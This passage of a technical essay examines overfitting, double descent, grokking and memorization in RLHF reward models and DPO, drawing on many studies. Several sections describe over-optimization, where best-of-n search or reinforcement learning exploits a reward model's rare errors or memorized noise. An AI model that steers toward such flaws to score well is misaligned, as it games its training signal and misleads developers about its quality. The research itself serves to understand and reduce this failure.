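Suppose that labels are +1 or −1, that one in six is flipped at random, as in the earlier estimate for InstructGPT, and that the strong features indicate the right label equally clearly for every input. The best linear prediction is then ±0.67, and the label noise has a variance of 0.56. With 100,000 weak directions, fitting the noise adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Only an error of more than six standard deviations could change a prediction's sign, so the model makes practically no mistakes on new inputs. With 2,000 weak directions, the standard deviation is between 0.53 and 0.75, and the model gets 11% to 19% of new inputs wrong.

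This calculation uses squared error, while reward models train on the logistic loss, under which gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin solution. With 100,000 weak directions, that solution is almost the same as the minimum-norm fit because nearly every training example ends up exactly on the margin.

Neural networks are harder to analyze. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, describe a theorem by Frei and colleagues about networks with two layers. Such networks can fit flipped labels and still come close to the lowest possible error on certain kinds of data, but the proof requires that the number of examples not exceed the order of the number of input dimensions. Many other positive results have a similar restriction. Mallinar and colleagues asked what happens when the kind of data stays the same and the training set keeps growing, and they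 distinguished three outcomes:

| Type of overfitting | Error on new two-way choices as the training set grows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | approaches the lowest possible error | networks stopped early |
| Tempered | settles above the lowest possible error but below 50% | networks trained until they fit every label; copying the label of the most similar training example |
| Catastrophic | approaches 50%, the error of random guessing | regression with exactly as many parameters as examples |

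A method that copies the label of the nearest training example is "tempered". If one label in six is wrong at random, it gives the wrong answer about one time in six, however large the training set. Taking a vote among several neighbors, and slowly increasing their number as the training set grows, would average out the errors. The table lists early stopping as benign, even though a network stopped early doesn't fit every label, because Mallinar and colleagues classify methods by their error on new data.

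Researchers flipped some of the labels in a set of animal and vehicle images, then trained a large classifier to tell the two apart until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Its test error rose with the share of flipped labels and leveled off above zero as they added more data, a pattern called tempered overfitting. On handwritten digits, they trained a smaller network for one epoch and an identical one until it fitted every label. The first network's behavior was benign, and the second's was tempered. If reward models behave like these classifiers, fitting every wrong label will reduce their accuracy somewhat, and collecting more labels of the same quality won't fully restore it.

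### Other optimizers and other kinds of data

The original theorem concerns the weight vector with the smallest ordinary length, which suits plain gradient descent. But in some settings Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, leads to the solution whose largest single weight is as small as possible. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) gave conditions for benign overfitting under other measures of length, but assumed normally distributed inputs. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) removed that assumption for a broad family of measures, including the one associated with Adam.

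For the Adam-like measure, their conditions again require many more weak features than examples, but the size of a weak feature times the number of weak features must also be much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. In the example with 100,000 features of ±0.01, this product is 1,000 and $\sqrt{n}$ is about 32, so the example meets the condition for gradient descent but not this one. Because this measure counts only the largest weight, the model can use all the weak features at once while keeping the measure small, and it may use them to fit the signal too. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so failing it doesn't prove that overfitting is harmful.

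Barzilai and Shamir also found that when the solution minimizes the sum of the absolute weights, whether fitting noise is benign can depend on the distribution of the features. It can be benign for normally distributed features, but with features that take only two values, they constructed an example in which the added error is at least $\sigma^2 \log n/9$ with probability at least 1/5, a bound that grows with the number of examples, $n$. The two-valued features lead the solution to minimize its largest error on the signal instead of its average error, so one extreme label can distort the fit. The example needs more than $2^n$ features, so it is more a warning about the theory's assumptions than a model of real training.

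### Does preference data meet the conditions?

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that training only a reward model's last layer amounts to logistic regression on differences. The input is the difference between the two responses' features, and the label records which response won. Overfitting would be benign if a few strong feature directions predicted the winner, many weak directions were left over, labeling errors averaged out, and new pairs came from the same source as the training pairs.

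Some evidence suggests that preference data contains a strong, simple signal. InstructGPT's reward models predicted labels about as often as labelers agreed with one another, so the labelers' choices shared a good deal that a model could learn. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, measured the representations of statements that express or reject a particular behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, the averages of the two groups were about 5 units apart for one behavior and 18 for another, while the representations were about 140 units long. Such a gap can be a strong signal if the other variation is spread over thousands of directions. But these datasets test one behavior at a time with yes-or-no answers, while ordinary comparisons mix accuracy, tone, length and much else.

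A linear last layer usually has too few weak directions for benign overfitting. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features per representation, and Xie and colleagues trained their reward models on 80,000 comparisons. A linear layer on those features couldn't fit 80,000 noisy labels. It could fit 1,000, but even if all 4,096 directions were equally strong, $n/R_k$ would be about 0.24, and unequal strengths would make the ratio worse.

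Training the whole network adjusts billions of parameters and probably provides many more usable directions. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models in their parameters, and Bartlett and colleagues note that the variances can then decline slowly, as benign overfitting requires. Their theorem still doesn't apply, because it assumes that the inputs are built from independent components, and a network's features aren't. We therefore can't infer from a language model's parameter count how much harm fitting noise will do.

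The labeling errors only partly meet the requirement. The theorem allows errors to be more frequent on close pairs, as long as they average out to zero for every kind of input. A bias that most annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, doesn't average out, and the model learns it as part of the signal no matter how many weak directions there are. The theorem also assumes independent examples. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses at once, so one misjudged response could produce as many as eight wrong labels, which all involve the same text and so reinforce one another instead of canceling.

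The assumption that new pairs come from the same source is the hardest to meet in RLHF, because the language model's responses change as it learns to score well. In the example with one label in six flipped and 100,000 weak directions, the weights that encode memorized noise form a vector of length about 7.5, compared with about 0.67 for the signal's weights. On an ordinary new pair, the noise weights contribute only about 0.07, because the pair's weak features point in random directions. If those features lined up perfectly with the noise weights, the contribution would be about 24, far more than the signal's 0.67. Ordinary test pairs would almost never line up this way, but reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses and could move toward such features, as far as real text allows. Overfitting that is benign on held-out comparisons can therefore become harmful once a language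 model trains against the reward model.

### What theorists have proved about preference learning

The main results on how DPO generalizes describe an early stage of training, before the model has fitted noisy labels. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, studied DPO with correct labels and single-token responses. Their data contain a pair of clusters for each concept, such as a willingness to take risks. The model should answer "yes" to statements in the cluster that fits the concept and "no" to statements in the other.

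The proof tracks each reward margin during training. A training example raises the margin of another example if the two have similar representations and the same preferred answer. If the clusters are narrow and the concepts distinct enough, then with high probability every training pair soon has a positive margin, which means the model ranks it correctly. The margins then all lie between about 0.03 and 1.10, so the model gives each preferred answer a probability of at most 75%.

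New examples from the same clusters behave like the training examples, which gives a bound on the error rate. With $K$ concepts and $Q$ examples per cluster, the simplified bound is

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

Even for a single concept, $Q$ must exceed about 5.6 billion before this bound falls below 1 and rules anything out. The paper's appendix gives a version that is tighter for very narrow clusters. The theorem explains how DPO can generalize but doesn't predict the accuracy of a real model. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, margins on both training and test data grew more slowly when Im and Li added concepts, as the theory predicts.

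Im and Li's 2025 paper adds flipped labels and covers IPO and other losses as well as DPO. In their model, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero as long as the share of flipped labels is below one half by a safety margin. This margin shrinks as the dataset grows. For data that is not well separated, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of flipped labels. Flipping 25% of the labels therefore multiplies the requirement by about 4, and flipping 40% by 25. Im and Li cite an estimate of 25% to 30% noise for HH-RLHF.

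They tested this by flipping labels in two datasets of yes-or-no questions about a model's own behavior and training for two epochs. Accuracy held up better on the behavior whose two groups of statements lay farther apart. For both behaviors, an instruction-tuned model withstood flipped labels best and a smaller model worst, which matched how well each model separated the groups. Good representations from earlier training may therefore partly explain why preference training tolerates bad labels.

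But this robustness differs from benign overfitting, in which the model fits the wrong labels and their effects cancel elsewhere. If a model in Im and Li's setting ranks nearly all new pairs correctly, it must also rank most of the flipped training pairs correctly, and therefore against their recorded labels. It has not fitted most of the wrong labels because the correct ones had more influence on training. The theorem supports stopping early but provides little evidence about a DPO model that has fitted 100% of its noisy comparisons.

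Later and related results have the same limitation. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects the loss for a known rate of flipped labels, so that its average equals the loss on clean labels. The correction subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label. For a pair that the model can fit, the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so the pressure toward infinite rewards remains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested noise on 300,000 comparisons, 33.6% of which had different labels from a noiseless version. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, though the fit was slightly looser, and the accompanying theory requires more comparisons when labels are noisy. The paper suggests that the noise averages out over additional samples. There seems to be no theorem yet on how well a language model generalizes after fitting every label in a noisy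 set of comparisons.

### When memorizing is necessary

The theory of benign overfitting explains why memorizing can be harmless. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that it can also be necessary for good accuracy. By his definition, a model has memorized an example's label if it gives that label when trained with the example but probably wouldn't when trained without it.

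His argument concerns data with a long tail, where many kinds of cases are each rare but together make up a sizable share of the data. A training set of $n$ examples then contains many kinds of cases exactly once. Some are so rare that they will practically never occur again, so memorizing them doesn't help. Others have a frequency of about one in $n$ and will come up again. A single example isn't enough to tell the two apart, so a model has to memorize both to do well on the cases that recur.

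Feldman illustrates the loss in accuracy with 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of cases, where the frequency of each kind is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. If there are ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error rate is around 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. Feldman also points to training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of each example. On images of house numbers, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for ordinary training of the same model.

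The argument extends to noisy labels. Suppose a dataset contains only one comparison about how to word a condolence letter in a particular language, and nothing else in the data helps with such letters. If the comparison's label has a five-in-six chance of being right, a model that memorizes it will be right on similar pairs five times out of six on average, even though it sometimes memorizes a mistake, while a model that ignores it can only guess and will be right half the time. This assumes that what the model learns from one example carries over to others of the same kind, which Feldman calls coupling.

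Coupling also connects the two theories. In Bartlett and colleagues' interpolator, a memorized error has little effect on other predictions because other inputs barely share the directions that encode it. Letters of the same rare kind might share those directions, so memorizing one letter's label could change predictions for the others like it and leave the rest unchanged. Whether this makes those predictions more accurate depends on how often the label is right.

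This is an argument against some remedies for overfitting when preferences are uncommon. Early stopping and Zhu and colleagues' smoothing both weaken labels that few other comparisons support. Some of those labels are mistakes, but others are the only evidence of what people want in unusual situations. Feldman argues that limits on memorization can disproportionately harm less frequent subgroups. An average over all validation pairs could improve while the model gets worse for a small group of users.

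Preference data may be a harder case than those Feldman considered. He notes that standard benchmarks have few wrong labels, mostly on atypical examples. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing wrong labels can degrade performance when noise is high, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare cases can help a model handle new combinations of them.

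The argument also applies more to rare situations than to minority views. Suppose most annotators prefer a short answer to a common question and a few prefer a long one. The training data contains many similar comparisons, so the model can infer the majority's choice. Memorizing the few dissenting labels would make it worse at predicting the next annotator's choice, and Feldman says memorizing can be harmful in such cases. A dissenting label looks like a mistake unless the prompt contains something about the person asking. With that information, the dissenters would form a small group of their own, and memorizing their labels could help the model serve them.

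## Double descent and whether preference training reaches it

In the linear examples above, memorizing noise did more harm with 2,000 weak directions than with 100,000. It would have done the most harm with about 1,000 directions, one for each training example. That is the peak of a curve called double descent. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises until the model can just fit every training label, and then falls again. Error can follow the same curve as training continues. If preference training followed this curve, a model whose held-out accuracy had begun to fall might recover with more training.

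### Model size, training time and amount of data

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, described double descent for model size. In one experiment they computed random features of 10,000 images of handwritten digits and trained only the weights on those features. As they added features, test error first followed the textbook U shape, falling and then rising. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model first fitted every label but classified new images no better than chance. With more features, the error fell below the bottom of the U. They found similar curves for small neural networks and for random forests, which average many decision trees.

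Their explanation is that at the peak only one set of weights fits the labels, so training has to use it even if the weights are large. With more features, many sets of weights fit, and training can find one with smaller weights that gives a smoother function. In a toy example with ten data points, the size of the weights, adjusted for the number of features, fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000.

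Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended this to larger networks, to training time and to the amount of data. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly:

$$\mathrm{EMC} = \max\{\,n : \text{average training error on } n \text{ examples} \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 as a rule of thumb. They hypothesize that test error behaves unusually when effective complexity is close to the size of the training set. Making a network larger or training it longer raises its effective complexity.

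To test the effect of training time, "Deep Double Descent" trained networks of different widths for up to 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the training images mislabeled. In the widest networks, test error fell, rose as the networks came close to fitting every label, and fell again. Medium-sized networks barely fit every label by the end of training, so their test error fell and then rose, and stopping early would have been best. In networks too small to fit the labels, test error fell throughout training.

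More data moves the peak, because fitting a larger dataset requires a more complex training procedure. At some model sizes, a translation model trained on 18,000 examples did worse than one trained on 4,000, because the larger dataset had shifted the peak toward those sizes.

### A least-squares example

Linear regression shows how high the peak is and what lies beyond it. Suppose there are $n = 100$ examples with $p$ independent, normally distributed features of equal strength. The label is a weighted sum of those features, with variance $S$, plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact expected error. Leaving out the noise in the new label itself, which no model can predict, it is

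$$\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{p}{n-p-1} & \text{if } p\le n-2\\[2ex] S\left(1-\dfrac{n}{p}\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{n}{p-n-1} & \text{if } p\ge n+2\end{cases}$$

Between these two ranges the expected error is infinite. The terms with $\sigma^2$ are the error from fitting noise, and the term with $S$ is the error from signal the model fails to learn. The last column below assumes the signal's variance is five times the noise variance.

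| Features | Cost of noise, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Share of signal lost | Total error, in units of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 95 | 23.8 | 0% | 23.8 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% | 11.6 |
| 180 | 1.27 | 44% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% | 4.6 |

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the peak by considering what happens when one example is added. To fit the new label without disturbing the earlier fits, the model can change its weights only along directions where the earlier examples have no component. With 100 features and 99 earlier examples, there is one such direction, and the new example's component along it is typically about 1. Correcting an error of 1 in the label then takes a weight change of about 1, which shifts predictions on other inputs by about 1. If the component is only 0.1, the shift is ten times as large. With 1,000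 features and the same number of earlier examples, there are 901 such directions, the new example's combined component along them is about 30, and the shift is only about 0.03.

The same reasoning explains why more data can increase the error. With 1,000 features, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, Nakkiran's approximate formula gives an error of 0.19 for 900 examples, 1.0 for 990 and 0.10 for 1,100.

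The error that noise adds is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so noisier labels make the peak higher, and without noise this example would have no peak. Label noise has a similar effect in neural networks. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, test error leveled off near the point of interpolation, and adding wrong labels turned this plateau into a peak. Their intuition is that a network that can only just fit the data has to distort its whole function to fit a wrong label, while a larger one can fit it with little effect elsewhere.

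They also saw peaks with correct labels, on a harder image dataset and in translation, and concluded that the underlying cause is whatever the model can't capture in the labels. The least-squares formula supports this, since features missing from the model add their variance to $\sigma^2$. Differences in taste between annotators could therefore raise a peak as much as labeling mistakes do.

### When the second descent is worth reaching

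At 1,000 features, noise adds almost no error, but the model has lost 90% of the signal. This is because the smallest weight vector that fits 100 examples must lie in the space those examples span, which covers only 100 of the 1,000 dimensions. The model's total error is 4.6, barely better than the 5.0 it would get by always predicting the average and much worse than the 1.0 of a model with 50 features. Error in the second descent is lowest at about 180 features and then rises again.

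The result changes if the signal lies in high-variance directions. If ten features of variance 1 carry the whole signal and the other 990 have a variance of about 0.01 each, the weights on those ten shrink by only about 9%, and the total error is roughly 0.25. Regression on the ten features alone has a lower error, 0.11, but it requires knowing in advance which ten they are.

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues proved both patterns in a more general setting. When features are equally strong, the error eventually returns to that of predicting nothing, and a well-chosen penalty on large weights beats interpolation at every model size. When the signal is aligned with the strongest directions, the error can keep falling as features are added. In their example, every feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables,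 so each new feature adds information about those variables. Preference data may have this structure if a few broad qualities of a response decide most comparisons, but the effective ranks discussed earlier also have to be favorable.

### How far preference training is from these conditions

Preference data is probably noisy enough for double descent. In image classifiers, *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) found no double descent over training time when fewer than 2.5% of labels were wrong, but strong double descent in wide networks when 10% were wrong. By the earlier estimate, about one in six of InstructGPT's labels is wrong.

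The models are also large enough, but effective complexity depends on training as well as size, and reward models usually get very little training. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models of up to 72 billion parameters without using any comparison twice. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried training its reward model for longer, but a single epoch gave the best results. In one epoch, a model trains on each comparison only once, so it has little chance to memorize the wrong labels.

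Cohere's *Command A* (2025) reports that reward models memorized their training data so heavily that their performance collapsed in a second epoch. This could be the rise in test error that precedes a second descent, or ordinary overfitting with no recovery. Telling them apart would require much more training, and a developer who can return to the best checkpoint has little reason to do it.

Learning rates support the same conclusion. Nakkiran and colleagues used 0.0001 with Adam, while *Nemotron-Cascade* used 0.000002 and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used between 0.000001 and 0.000004. These numbers aren't directly comparable, since larger networks generally need smaller steps. Still, *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Liu and Flanigan, 2023) found that a low learning rate can remove the peak altogether. Near the peak, gradient descent makes very slow progress in the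 weakest directions, which also need the largest weights, so training stops before it reaches the harmful solution.

Liu and Flanigan could bring the peak back by training for longer. In their random-feature experiments, this usually meant training 200 to 400 times longer after the models had reached zero training error. For a DPO run that fitted all its comparisons after three epochs, the same ratio would mean 600 to 1,200 epochs. They concluded that double descent is unlikely to be a problem in practice. Their result also makes double descent an unlikely explanation for improvement, because test error can't fall from a peak it never reached. In their larger models, with more than three times as many features as examples, a lower learning rate made almost no difference to test error.

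Some DPO models, such as Zephyr, fit nearly all of their comparisons. Under Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis, a model that has only just done so is near the peak, not beyond it. If such a model writes better responses than the one it started from, the second descent is probably not the reason.

Pretraining makes the comparison less certain. The networks in the classic experiments started with random weights and learned their features from the noisy data, while a language model already has useful ones. If developers train only a final layer on 4,096 fixed features, the setting resembles the regression example, and with squared error the peak would come at about 4,096 comparisons. With the logistic loss the peak comes later, because ranking a pair correctly is easier than matching an exact number. *Investigating the Impact of Model Complexity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a peak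 when training only the last part of a small transformer, but it used a single layer and test sets of 20 examples.

Many developers train low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave each original weight matrix fixed and add to it the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is the adapter's rank. At rank 16, an adapter for one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, so even a small adapter can have more parameters than there are preference comparisons to train on. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) studied pretrained models with possibly mislabeled data and found that whether a second descent appears depends on how far the rank is raised. It tested ranks beyond the model's width, while practical adapters usually have ranks far below it. *LoRA-MGPO* (2025) also reports double descent with adapters, but the test loss it describes has a different shape,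 because it rises, falls and rises again.

### The nearest experiments

No published test seems to have followed a reward model or DPO model through a peak and a second descent. Such a test would involve training on the same noisy comparisons for hundreds of epochs and tracking accuracy on held-out pairs rather than validation loss, because growing margins can raise the loss even when accuracy doesn't fall.

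Evidence from language modeling is mixed. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports 24,000 training runs on repeated data, using models that generate text by gradual refinement instead of one token at a time. With enough epochs, validation loss rose for every model size and amount of data. A minority of the runs that varied model size showed double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale, and suggests early stopping as one possible reason.

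Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked for double descent in a setting closer to the second stage of RLHF. They trained five small networks to cross a simulated frozen lake and tracked policy entropy, a measure of how random an agent's choices are. In the smaller networks, entropy fell quickly to near zero. In the largest, it stayed high for much longer before falling, and in another it rose again around episode 3,500. Veselý and colleagues interpret this as double descent, but they didn't measure performance in new environments, which they name as the next step. An agent can also become more certain of a bad policy, so falling entropy alone doesn't show better generalization.

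### Grokking

Another kind of late improvement is grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first described it in networks trained on small tables of mathematical operations. A network might be trained on some of the answers in a modular division table and tested on the rest. It first memorized the training answers and did no better than chance on the others. Long after it had overfitted, its accuracy on those other answers could rise from chance to perfect. Networks with smaller training sets needed more training before this happened.

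Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace the delay to the size of the weights. Training loss is near zero for any weights above a certain size, while test loss is low only within a narrower range. A network that starts with large weights can fit the training data quickly, but its weights then take a long time to shrink into that range, usually through weight decay, a penalty that pulls them toward zero. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking on images and language and to remove it from mathematical tasks.

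*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) argues that both phenomena occur because a network learns different patterns at different speeds. In double descent, the rules of thumb a network learns first work fairly well on new data, memorization then spoils some of their predictions, and patterns it learns more slowly, which generalize better, eventually take over. In grokking, the early rules don't work on new data, so test accuracy stays near chance until the slowly learned pattern takes over.

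Even if grokking and double descent share a mechanism, grokking is a poor model for training on preference comparisons. One exact rule explains every answer in a division table, but no rule can predict every choice made by annotators who disagree with one another. Reward models also reach useful held-out accuracy within one epoch, without a long period at chance. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found delayed improvement on particular groups of tasks, but the model as a whole never suddenly began to generalize.

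### Learning from a single problem

Reinforcement learning can also keep improving a model after it has solved its training problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model received a reward whenever its final answer matched the recorded one. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 36.0% to a best of 74.0%, close to the 75.2% it reached when trained instead on 1,209 problems that included this one.

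Before step 100, the model was already solving the sail problem almost every time. Between then and step 1,540, its average score on six math tests rose by another 3.4 percentage points. With a different training problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, the model began to mix its correct calculation with unreadable text in several languages, but its answers to test problems remained clear and accurate.

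Much of the improvement probably did not come from new mathematical knowledge. The model could already do nearly all of the sail problem before training, and Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gains from some training problems to better answer formatting. They also distinguish the effect from grokking, because removing weight decay made almost no difference. The late gains depended more on a term in the loss that encouraged varied outputs, and without it the model improved little after step 150.

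This was not double descent, because test scores did not get worse and then recover. The late gains also did not appear with the full set of 1,209 problems, where test scores began to drop before training accuracy had leveled off. The training data also differs from preference comparisons, since DPO uses the same two responses to a prompt in every epoch, while the math model wrote 1,024 new solutions at each step, or more than 1.4 million by step 1,400.

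RLHF is closer to this experiment because the language model also keeps writing new responses, but its rewards come from a reward model that can be wrong. Wang and colleagues tested wrong rewards by changing the recorded answer from 12.8 to 4, which the model sometimes gave before training. The model learned to answer 4, and its best MATH500 score was 57.0%, compared with 74.8% for the original answer in the same set of tests. Training on an absurd answer, 929725, did less harm, and the best score was 64.4%, probably because the model almost never wrote that answer, so it was rarely rewarded.

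## Reward models trained past their best validation loss

When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on comparisons from all prompts shuffled together, it overfitted within a single pass. The comparisons came from rankings, and a ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, or 36 for nine responses. Shuffling, which is normal practice for a classifier, treats the comparisons as unrelated examples, but those from the same ranking share texts.

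Each of nine responses appears in eight comparisons. After shuffling, these usually land in different batches, the groups of examples that a model processes before each update. One pass through the comparisons can therefore update the model on the same response up to eight times, or $K-1$ times for $K$ responses. The reward model tended to overfit when it trained on its data more than once, and a single pass through the shuffled comparisons already trained it on each response several times.

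Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by putting all of a prompt's comparisons into the same batch. For a prompt with nine responses, the model then scores each response once, and the 36 comparisons are combined into one gradient for a single weight update. Suppose all nine scores start equal. Each win pushes a response's score up by half a unit and each loss pushes it down by the same amount, so the top response gets a net push of +4, the bottom one −4, and the middle one, with four wins and four losses, gets none. In a shuffled dataset, the middle response's wins and losses arrive at different times, so the model can partly fit each one before it sees the next.

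The change greatly improved accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons. It also saved computation, because the network processes nine responses instead of 36 pairs. Some of the improvement may instead have come from weighting every prompt equally. The new loss averages over each prompt's comparisons, while in a shuffled dataset a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as one with four.

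Even after this fix, Ouyang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, on about 33,000 prompts. Training for more epochs quickly worsened the validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. They reported this worsening for the loss, which can rise just because a model becomes overconfident, even if its accuracy doesn't fall.

### Whether the model memorized its labelers

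A reward model could also overfit to the people who labeled its data. In the test on unfamiliar labelers described earlier, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. The drop is small but probably real, since it is larger than the uncertainty reported for either figure. Guessing would give 50%, so the models kept seven-eighths of their advantage over chance.

Most of what the reward models had learned was therefore common to the labelers. They also had little chance to learn any one labeler's taste, because a reward model receives only the prompt and the response, not the labeler's identity. It can still learn the average taste of the labelers in its training data, which may explain the small drop.

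The test is weaker evidence about people in general. These labelers had passed the same screening, followed the same instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. A separate group of labelers, who had not gone through the screening and had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's about as often as the screened labelers did. But they came from the same contracting companies, so this test was also fairly narrow.

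### One epoch or several

Later researchers came to treat one epoch of training as standard for reward models. How well the evidence supports this depends partly on whether researchers measured loss or accuracy.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model until held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. They used three datasets with between 18,000 and 100,000 comparisons each. In a separate analysis they trained for five epochs, and held-out accuracy still did not fall significantly, though validation loss may well have risen.

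The models had memorized little, so this result does not show that memorizing is harmless. Singhal and colleagues averaged each training comparison's margin over the second to fifth epochs, and most of the averages were close to zero. The models still gave nearly equal scores to the two responses in most comparisons after training on them five times, so they were far from interpolation.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with LoRA adapters for two epochs, because validation loss leveled off during the second and did not improve in the third. When they updated all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model, they trained for one epoch, because they considered full fine-tuning more prone to overfitting. That seems plausible, since adapters restrict how the weights can change. But the full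 fine-tuning run also used a different model, more data, a batch size of 512 instead of 16 and a learning rate one-fifth as high, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of adapters.

More recent practice is just as mixed. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models and found that more than one epoch can help, contrary to what they call the accepted best practice. They measured accuracy on their benchmark, which consists mostly of new prompts from real users. As noted earlier, though, Nvidia and Cohere had better results that year with a single epoch.

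These results are compatible if the right number of epochs depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and how often responses recur within an epoch. Changing the labels during training, as Zhu and colleagues did with iterative data smoothing, can also postpone the rise in loss. One epoch is a cautious default, especially for full fine-tuning. If a developer can measure held-out accuracy during training, Singhal and colleagues' rule of training until it stops rising makes more sense than a fixed number of epochs. The rule avoids ending training merely because the model's margins have grown, but it won't catch errors that the held-out comparisons don't contain.

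### Validation results and resistance to optimization

Two reward models with nearly the same validation loss can behave very differently once someone searches for responses that score well. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models of 44 million parameters on the same comparisons for five epochs. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. In place of human judges, a reward model with 7 billion parameters provided the training labels and later the true scores of the responses chosen in the search.

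They tested the small reward models with best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As $n$ increased, up to 12,500, some of the reward models began to pick responses that the large model scored lower, which is called over-optimization. The reward model with the highest validation loss did not have this problem, but others with lower losses did.

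Rare errors could explain this. Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one poor response in a thousand. A validation set of 2,000 pairs would contain about four such responses, too few to change the average loss much. But 12,500 responses to a single prompt would contain about twelve, and one of them would probably get the highest score. Reward models trained with different seeds can make different rare errors, which is a reason to combine several, for instance by using the lowest score.

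The finding covers only small differences in loss between five nearly identical models trained on labels without noise. Larger differences may well matter. Coste and colleagues themselves trained every model on all the available data, reasoning that less data leads to higher validation loss and poorer performance.

InstructGPT is a less controlled example with much larger models. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss than 6-billion-parameter ones, but their training was less stable. In preliminary experiments, Ouyang and colleagues found that the smaller reward models produced equally strong language models in reinforcement learning, so they used the 6-billion-parameter size throughout.

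Reward models with similar held-out accuracy can also differ substantially on other kinds of data. Yang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the text of the chosen responses as well as to score responses, which helps preserve the features the network learned in pretraining. With a 2-billion-parameter model and 400,000 training comparisons, this raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source only slightly, from 72.1% to 73.2%. Accuracy rose more, from 73.4% to 79.8%, on HHH-Alignment, a test set with different kinds of prompts and responses.

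The benefit carried over to best-of-$n$ sampling. Yang and colleagues tested this with 7-billion-parameter reward models trained on 20,000 comparisons, using another reward model as the stand-in for the truth. The average score that model gave the chosen responses rose by 1.5 with their method and by 0.5 with ordinary training. Accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons may therefore better predict how well a reward model will work in use than accuracy on comparisons like those in its training data.

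### Why a less accurate reward model can train a better policy

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly a reward model improves the policy, the language model being trained. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. If all the responses get nearly the same score, the updates are tiny, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

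Suppose a policy writes three kinds of response and almost never a fourth, garbled text:

| Response | How often the policy writes it | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Fair | 45% | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| Poor | 45% | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Garbled | almost never | 0 | 0 |

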